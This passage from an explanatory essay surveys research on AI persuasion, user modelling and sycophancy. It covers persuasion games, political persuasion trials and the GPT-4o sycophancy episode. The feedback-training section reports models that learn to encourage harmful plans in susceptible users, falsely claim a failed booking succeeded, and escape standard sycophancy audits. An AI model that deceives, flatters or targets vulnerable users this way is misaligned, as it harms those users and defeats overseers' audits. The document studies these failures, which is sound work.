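The two groups showed no detectable difference. People who saw the aggressive list could expect higher returns, but only by accepting more risk. That would suit only some of them, and the adviser had no way to know which. A user model, or just a question about how much loss the person could bear, could have improved the recommendation itself.

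Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In other studies they cite, being able to question and argue with an AI sometimes helped people more than a fixed explanation did in judging when to rely on it, but could also lead them to rely on it too much when it was wrong. The physicians who followed a language model's mistaken answers about skin conditions show that expertise only partly protects people from this.

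Suppose 100 patients each lean towards one of two treatments and an adviser recommends the other. The recommended treatment would serve the aims of 60 patients better, and the other 40 would do better with the treatment they already lean towards. If half of each group follows the advice, 50 patients end up with the better treatment, made up of 30 who followed good advice and 20 who ignored bad advice. If the adviser tailors its arguments and 70% of each group follows the advice, that number rises only to 54.

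In general, if the adviser is right in a share a of these disagreements, and tailoring raises uptake by Δ for good and bad advice equally, the share of patients who end up with the better treatment changes by

$$\Delta\,(2a-1)$$

With a = 0.6 and Δ = 0.2, this gives the 4 extra patients. If the adviser is right about only 40 of the 100, the same rise in uptake leaves 4 more patients with the worse treatment. If the adviser is right about 50, the number with the worse treatment doesn't change.

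An explanation can do much more good if it helps patients tell good advice from bad. Suppose the adviser is again right about 60 patients and wrong about 40, and its explanation leads 70% of the first group and 30% of the second to follow the advice. Then 54 patients follow the advice, and 70 end up with the better treatment. The persuasive adviser had 70 followers but only 54 good outcomes, so a researcher who measured only uptake would pick the wrong adviser.

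Nobody could make this comparison in the stock trial, because no ranking was correct for everyone. The researchers could still have checked whether people's final rankings suited their own priorities, as some trials of decision aids check whether patients' choices match their values. The AI's ranking was unrelated to those priorities, so there is no reason to expect that following it helped.

Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers and relationships. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the study, participants later reported that they had followed the AI's advice. According to the study's title, however, the advice did not improve their well-being. Well-being is an indirect measure of decision quality, since a person can choose well and feel no happier. Even so, people's willingness to follow the AI's advice is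 not evidence that the advice was good.

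## Whether persuasion depends on knowing the person

The AI systems in these trials usually persuaded people whether or not they tailored their messages. This affects how much safer an AI adviser would be without the ability to work out what each person believes and wants. Removing that ability should make the adviser a much weaker manipulator if it relies on it to persuade, but will protect people less than its designers hope if it persuades by other means.

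### A game of selective facts

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities with a game called MindGames. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them.

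In the researchers' example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. Suppose the target likes all three things equally, and gives a proposal one point for each thing it raises and subtracts one for each thing it lowers. Suppose also that C starts one point ahead.

| Facts the target has | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
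| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its first choice in a tie) |
| Also that C makes language models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing two of the missing facts and withholding the other two. Revealing nothing fails, and revealing all four also fails because in every game the other side, if fully informed, would choose a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Like the prosecutor who designs an investigation, the persuader gains by controlling which true facts the other side learns.

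Which facts to reveal depends on what the target knows and values. In half the games the persuader could see this on the screen (the "revealed" condition). In the other half it had to find out by asking (the "hidden" condition). A persuader that ignored the target and revealed n facts at random, possibly repeating itself, would win with probability

$$P(n)=\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{n}\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{n}+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^{n}\right]$$

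The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then choosing both helpful ones. A random persuader's chance of success peaks at 7.5%, with six facts.

Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target. The first was a simple bot that always picked the highest-scoring proposal, answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. The second was people who role-played in the bot's place, acting on values the researchers gave them. The third was people acting on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in April 2025.

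| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance in the hidden games, where it had to discover what the bot knew and wanted. In one printed game, it opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. The bot disliked both, and o3 didn't ask about its preferences until its fourth message. People asked more questions in the hidden games (6.1 per game, against 4.7 for o3) and revealed about half as many facts (2.5 against 5.3). *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern in an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, which won 78% of the revealed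 games but did no better than chance in the hidden ones.

### Persuading people instead of a bot

o3's weakness no longer mattered when the target was a person. In the hidden role-play games, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game, yet won half the time. People won about a third of their games, but the difference could be due to chance.

Moore and colleagues then worked out what the rational bot would have chosen given the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden role-play games, it would have gone along with o3 only 2% of the time, so o3 was mostly not winning by selecting the right facts. In a sample conversation about ocean energy, o3 told the target that the turbines' frames would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The game supplied only the direction of each effect, and o3 added these details.

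Some of the gap has a more innocent explanation. When two proposals tied, the bot stuck with its first choice, but a person could switch to the one the persuader wanted and be no worse off. Judged by their assigned values, people in the role-play games never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. They still did badly compared with what they would have chosen with full information. That comparison is a fair measure of decision quality here because the researchers knew exactly what each target was supposed to want. Targets could earn a dollar each time they picked the best proposal, but they earned only nine cents on average.

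For the results with human targets, the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. This removed 182 of 413 role-play games and 224 of the 422 games that used people's own values. The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18. When the researchers put the dropped games back in, o3's gain from seeing people's knowledge and values was no longer statistically significant. The finding that o3 beats chance against people in hidden games is well supported, but it is unclear how much seeing their knowledge and values adds.

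### What the failure against the bot means

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and o3 have different kinds of theory of mind. On this account, people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and can plan how to change someone's behaviour by changing their beliefs. o3 has learned which moves tend to accompany success, and does well when those moves happen to work or when someone tells it the relevant mental states.

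They add that other things could produce the same scores. o3 might be poor at planning over many turns or at keeping track of the information it has gathered. Its training on human conversation, in which people volunteer what they know and want, might also have suited it to a more cooperative partner. The bot used another language model to recognise questions and disclosures, and this model sometimes made mistakes, though its labels matched a human checker's on about nine in ten messages.

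As its 65% in revealed games suggests, o3 could evidently work out which facts would persuade a target whose state of mind it had been shown, and do so much better than people. Its main failing was not asking. This failing is an odd safeguard against manipulation, because an adviser that shared it would also serve patients badly, recommending surgery before finding out what they minded. It may also be easy to train away, since Sayres and colleagues had already built a health chatbot that asks before it answers.

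In the hidden condition of the 2026 paper, o3 did not have the on-screen summary, but the human targets still told it what they preferred and what worried them, and it replied to what they said. The paper's title is therefore also not evidence that o3 persuaded people without any information about them.

### Tests of other models

o3 was old by the end of 2026, and the closest test of later models uses a different task. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the Sally-Anne story around. Instead of predicting where Sally would look for her marble, a model had to stage the scene so that Sally ended up with a particular belief. It did this by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving objects while they were or weren't watching. GPT-5 managed about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.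 All the models, like the people, found it easier to produce true beliefs than false ones, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

This doesn't overturn the MindGames result, because the model controlled where the characters went and knew what each had seen, so it had nothing to ask. The task tests the skill that o3 already had. GPT-5 and the other models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so neither experiment shows whether the strongest models of late 2026 would question the bot properly.

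Another way to test the claim is to add theory of mind to a persuader and see whether it persuades better. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, did this with a small model of three billion parameters. They had it list likely objections to its claim, and trained a second component to predict how far the listener agreed with each one. This model out-persuaded much larger ones, including GPT-4o, by a relative 39.4%. But the listeners were language models, so the result may not hold for people. In MindGames, human and programmed targets responded very differently to the same facts.

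### What moved 77,000 people

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model that tried to persuade them of a position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Across three experiments, the researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the person.

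| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal data | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict opinion change (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest added the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it to the AI's instructions. The other two trained models on such information and on details like age, gender and party. None of the three made the AI even one point more persuasive in any experiment.

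As in the stock trial, though, the AI in the comparison group could still learn about people from what they typed, so the 0.4 points measure only what personal data added to the conversation. In a separate comparison, some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, which are relative increases of 41% and 52%. These figures imply that the message moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10. Roughly a third of the conversation's effect therefore came from everything that conversation adds, including whatever the AI learns about the person.

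Some of the instructions were for the AI to use strategies that depend on the listener. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Both did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive, and the instruction to supply facts did best.

The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions. Most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it state more factual claims.

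When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, the share of its claims that they rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since a Llama model told to make facts up produced more false claims but was not detectably more persuasive.

### AI against expert debaters

If the volume of information is what persuades people, an AI that writes almost instantly should out-persuade even very good human persuaders, and should lose its lead when it has to write at their pace. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved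 people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Then 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. It had been writing nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent a minute and a half apart, its estimated lead fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

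Limiting the AI also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI's advantage probably comes from how fast it can deliver information.

That inference needs care because the limits shortened the messages, slowed them down and gave people time to think between them, all at the same time. The counts don't fit perfectly either. The coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, well under half as many as the slowed-down AI, and still tied with it, so good human persuaders evidently do something else that works.

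Knowing the listener doesn't seem to have made the human persuaders more effective. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why making more claims would persuade people, which their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the third explanation is right, an adviser that makes many claims has little need to know which one will convince the listener. For example, if each claim has a 10% chance of swaying the listener, 12 claims have a 72% chance of including at least one that does (1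 − 0.9¹²), and 37 claims have a 98% chance.

Whether this is manipulation also depends on the explanation. Someone who changes her mind because of several true and relevant facts has reasons she could endorse, unlike someone who is impressed by the length of the list. The participants were in a poor position to tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

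The AI was also better at changing behaviour. In a further experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect from those conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on donations were no longer detectable either.

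### Studies in which personal data helped

Two well-known studies suggest that knowing the person does help. In one, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues since extended to October 2025, reports that GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent when it had no personal data, and significantly better when it had a few personal details. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that, with those details, GPT-4 had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing the other person's agreement.

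That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.4 points, because it is a relative change in how often people moved towards their opponent at all, while the 0.4 points is an average distance on a 100-point scale. The 81.7% also compares GPT-4 with human opponents, whereas the effect of the personal data is the difference between GPT-4 with and without it. That difference must be smaller if GPT-4 without the data had any edge over people. According to Yazan and colleagues, the benefit appeared when people held their opinions weakly or moderately, but not when they felt strongly.

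Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit people's personality or politics. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people found the matched messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. Some of these outcomes are ratings of the message, which are weaker evidence than a change of mind. The messages were also short, with room for only one or two arguments, so the choice of arguments may have mattered more, as it did for the patient who would read only 3 facts out of 20. But length can't fully explain the results, because Noels and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4's short political messages worked no better when tailored to the individual reader.

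Experiments can overstate the effect of personal data if every participant gets tailored messages. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every participant got personalised answers, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that got answers without personalisation, and found no significant difference between the groups.

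Tailoring a message to someone can also make it less persuasive if the persuader guesses wrong about them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of charity appeals, found that messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

Personal data still seems to help persuasion somewhat in some settings, though usually less than better arguments do. Facts about people's lives raised uptake in the trial by Rahman and colleagues, and the 0.4-point effect in the largest study is clearly above zero.

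### What removing the user model would change

A report can steer people even if its analysis leaves out the reader. A 200-word message that was the same for every reader moved political opinions by about 7 points. A clinic's adviser with no information about its patients could list twenty true points in favour of surgery and three in favour of tablets, and many patients would probably book the operation.

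It does make the bias easier to catch, because a doctor or regulator can check the text in advance, as with a leaflet, and count how many claims favour each option. Patients can't be expected to do that themselves, given how poorly participants spotted false claims.

The same evidence weakens the case against advisers that do know their users. If a file on the person adds 0.4 points to an effect of about ten, then letting an adviser know that a patient wrongly expects a long scar may add little to its power to persuade her, and could make its advice much more useful. But the political experiments gave the AI people's demographics, opinions and reasons, and nothing about how they respond to fear or pressure, which a system trained on people's reactions might learn to use. The 0.4 points is also an average, so it could mean a tiny effect on everyone, or 4 points for one person in ten and nothing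 for the rest.

The bot could not be flattered, hurried or buried in detail, and against it, knowledge of the target's mind raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. The prosecutor in the courtroom example also needed to know how sure the judge had to be, because the judge reasoned perfectly. A patient who checks every claim and weighs it against her own values is hard to sway just by giving her more information, so an adviser who wanted to steer her would have to know which true facts to leave out.

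## How training on people's reactions can produce manipulation

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds. An adviser can also learn to manipulate people without that instruction. The danger arises when the system can model the person, its training rewards it for the person's reaction, and it has a way to affect the person, such as a conversation.

Many systems meet only two of these conditions. A poster campaign reaches people, and its designers keep whatever sells, but a poster can't adapt to each viewer. A program that predicts film ratings models viewers and learns from their reactions, but if only the studio sees its predictions, it can't affect the viewers. A navigation program may model a driver's habits and give her directions every day, but if its designers train it only on travel times, it doesn't learn from her reactions to its advice. A chatbot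 that remembers its users and learns from their ratings meets all three conditions.

### How approval turns a user model towards pleasing

Suppose a clinic trains its chatbot on patients' ratings, and consider only the patients whose plans have a drawback they have missed. The chatbot can point out the drawback or tell them that the plan is fine. One patient in ten wants reassurance. Of those who do, 90% approve of a reassuring answer and 30% of a candid one. Of the others, 50% approve of a reassuring answer and 80% of a candid one.

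| What the chatbot does | Answers that earn approval |
|---|---|
| Reassures everyone | 54% |
| Is candid with everyone | 75% |
| Reassures only the patients who want it | 81% |

At the start of training, the chatbot's answers vary somewhat by chance. Reassuring answers earn lower ratings on average, so a chatbot that can't tell patients apart becomes more candid. But patients who write things like "I just need to know I'm doing the right thing" tend to rate reassurance highly. A chatbot that can detect such remarks learns to reassure the people who make them, although nobody intended it to.

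In general, being able to tell users apart raises the average rating by

$$\sum_u p(u)\,\max_a r(u,a)\;-\;\max_a\sum_u p(u)\,r(u,a)$$

where p(u) is the share of users of kind u, and r(u, a) is the average rating they give to answer a. This gain is never negative. Here it is 6 percentage points, all of it from telling a tenth of the patients what they want to hear. If r measured decision quality instead, the same formula would reward the chatbot for working out which fact each patient had missed.

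### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model learns this strategy through training. The experiment started with Llama 3 8B, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

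In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. In another setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.

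The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the model still targeted them when the researchers left out that clue.

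Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98⁵⁰). On standard tests of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the total. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the lies and left the model steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot. The filter had blocked one way of earning approval, but the model was still rewarded for approval.

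Language models can be poor stand-ins for people, as Bean's medical trial found, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real users. But it can happen even if only a small minority of users approve of answers that harm them, and some users very likely do.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the individual paid raters who judge its answers. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that raters share. In the terms used here, training on their ratings can teach it a manipulative population model, and training on users' ratings can add a manipulative user model.

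### When the system cannot tell who wants reassurance

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested whether hiding users' wishes from the system prevents the harm. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

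Before training, the model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong, and it told 61% of the other posters the same. Training without validation-seekers left the 34% figure almost unchanged. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training raised it by 3 or 4 points.

The model might have lost its ability to recognise fault, or it might have become more lenient. To find out, the researchers used two measures from signal-detection theory:

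$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

H is the share of blameless posters the model clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it is more lenient. As validation-seekers rose from none to half of the users, c fell by 0.46 and d′ did not fall. With these changes, the original model would clear about half of the at-fault posters and nearly four in five of the blameless ones.

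Asking for honesty hardly helped. After training, the model cleared a larger share of the posters who were at fault. The increase was 13 percentage points when posters made no request for honesty, and 11 points when they added one such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly".

The outcome changed when the researchers stated each user's goal during training. The model then judged at least 96% of posters who asked for validation not at fault, whether or not they were, and was stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who had other goals. Williams and colleagues found the same targeting. Removing the user model while keeping the reward therefore spread the harm to everyone, including people who wanted candour. The evidence comes mainly from one small model and simulated users, but it suggests that the reward needs fixing first. One proposal is consequence-invariant training,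 in which the effects of a system's answers never feed back into its training.

### Where sycophancy comes from

ChatGPT changed in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in the chatbot. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

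OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

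Paid raters and volunteers seem to be a weaker source of pressure towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between pairs of answers. In the dataset with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the weakest, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

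Language models show some sycophancy before any training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave way to such objections more often than the model it came from.

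Training a model to have a pleasant manner can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

### Memory and stored profiles

A stored profile gives a sycophantic system more to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students, then had five models answer requests for personal advice with and without this material. Adding a short memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

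Agreement is sometimes appropriate, so Bhattacharjee's team counted it only when the model should have corrected or questioned the user. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional people and tested 14 models. Placing the sender's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text itself did not cause the increase. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate.

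All 14 models became more agreeable with the right profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A system can evidently model its user without becoming much more sycophantic. But the researchers did no further training in this experiment, so a company that stops training on users' reactions may still find that adding a memory feature brings out tendencies the model already has.

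### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

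On a seven-point scale, people whom the chatbot endorsed felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would therefore reward answers that make people more convinced they are right and less willing to repair their relationships.

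The study had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. Across five studies, including one that lasted three weeks, they found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

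### Three accounts of manipulation

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Consider a financial adviser whose client panics at losses. She knows this and shows him a fund's ten-year returns instead of its daily ones. Suppose the fund's annual return averages μ = 7% with a standard deviation of σ = 15%, and returns follow a bell curve and are independent over time. The chance of a loss over T years is then

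$$P(\text{loss})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{T}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. The fund loses money on 49% of days, in 32% of years and over 7% of ten-year periods. All three figures are true, but they give very different impressions.

One account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a version of it in 2019. On this view, an adviser who chooses a chart to keep her client calm manipulates him if he doesn't realise why she chose it, even if the choice serves him well. The account explains why people feel used when they discover such a tactic. But it has trouble explaining why flattery and guilt-tripping can seem manipulative even when the target sees exactly what is going on.

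The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a form of a second account, on which manipulation bypasses a person's reason or fails to engage it enough. If the client is saving for a retirement decades away, the ten-year chart arguably helps him reason, because seeing daily losses would set off a panic that has little to do with his goal. A critic could reply that the adviser is still managing his feelings instead of reasoning with him. If he needs the money for a house next year, the chart is much more clearly manipulative, because it keeps the figure he most needs, the 32%, out of his deliberation.

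By the definition used here, an adviser manipulates someone only if she exploits a weakness in his reasoning. She works around the retirement saver's weakness and gives him a relevant reason to invest, but she exploits the house buyer's failure to ask about other periods.

Some philosophers also say that manipulation requires intending the effect, which is hard to establish for a trained model. Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning before it answered. That reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often included a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A definition of manipulation based on exploiting weakness is easier to apply, because an auditor can check whether the system gives susceptible people worse reasons than it gives everyone else.

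### Does disclosure settle the matter?

Suppose the adviser tells her client, "I'm showing you ten-year returns because losses upset you," but still doesn't mention the one-year figure.

| Is it manipulation? | Retirement, not told | Retirement, told | House next year, not told | House next year, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bypassing reason | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
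| Exploiting weakness | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Disclosure rules out manipulation only if manipulation has to be hidden. The house buyer now knows why she chose the chart, but he still doesn't know that he has about a one-in-three chance of a loss by the time he needs the money. Telling him the odds would help him more than explaining her motives.

Disclosing that advice comes from an AI does even less. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants read the same answers, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They trusted the AI less, yet its endorsement affected their judgement just as much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels.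 Neither study tested a disclosure of the method, such as "this answer agrees with you because people like you rate agreement highly".

### Covert and open persuasion compared

AI persuasion doesn't get its power from secrecy, according to the longest experiment so far. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, it began arguing covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

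Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with open persuasion moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth the size of the open one. The open chatbot changed participants' minds even though they rated it as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that discussed autumn.

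The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people about basic income. Four in ten participants in its group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did come up, the relevant sentences typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so the chatbot had much less room for the factual claims that seem to drive persuasion.

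Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive covert arguments was a fifth of the open one. Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of most covert arguments had had days or weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was about two fifths of the open one. That comparison is less reliable, because people with such recent openings may differ from the rest.

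Participants in the covert persuasion group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this would discourage companies from trying covert persuasion, and that outsiders could detect it by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time.

Neither safeguard works as well against sycophancy. The covert chatbot followed an instruction to argue against its users, and nobody had trained it on their reactions. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users, and Cheng's participants liked it more for doing so. People also bring it their quarrels and plans, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence them. If it flatters only the users who reward flattery, an auditor who asks it standard questions without those users' histories may not notice the flattery.

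## AI designs that leave the reader out of the analysis

A chatbot can tell which users to flatter only because it has learned what pleases people, so some researchers have asked whether AI systems could do useful work without learning about people at all. Others would let a system learn about people but give it no reason to influence them.

### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for the first approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" to mean whatever an AI system learns about people's preferences, judgement or behaviour, so the term covers both user models and population models.

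Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Before giving it the real city's data, engineers test it on invented cities, including some outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers have more reason to trust the designs if the AI doesn't model people, because a design that looks good then probably is good. If the AI does model people, the design may look good because the AI has learned what engineers approve of. They compare this to an exam, where a high mark is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if the student prepared by studying past papers.

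Suppose a share g of the AI's designs are good, and the engineers approve a share a of the good designs and a share b of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,b}$$

If half the designs are good and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned to make bad designs look convincing, so that the engineers approve 80% of the bad ones, the chance falls to 53%.

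Knowing about people could also improve the designs, since the passengers are people. But in this example, about 89% of the AI's designs would have to be good for the engineers' approval to be as reliable as it was before.

Even if a doctor checks a leaflet before a clinic prints it, an AI that knew which errors doctors tend to miss could write a misleading leaflet that passed the check. It would need only a model of doctors as a group, and no information about any patient.

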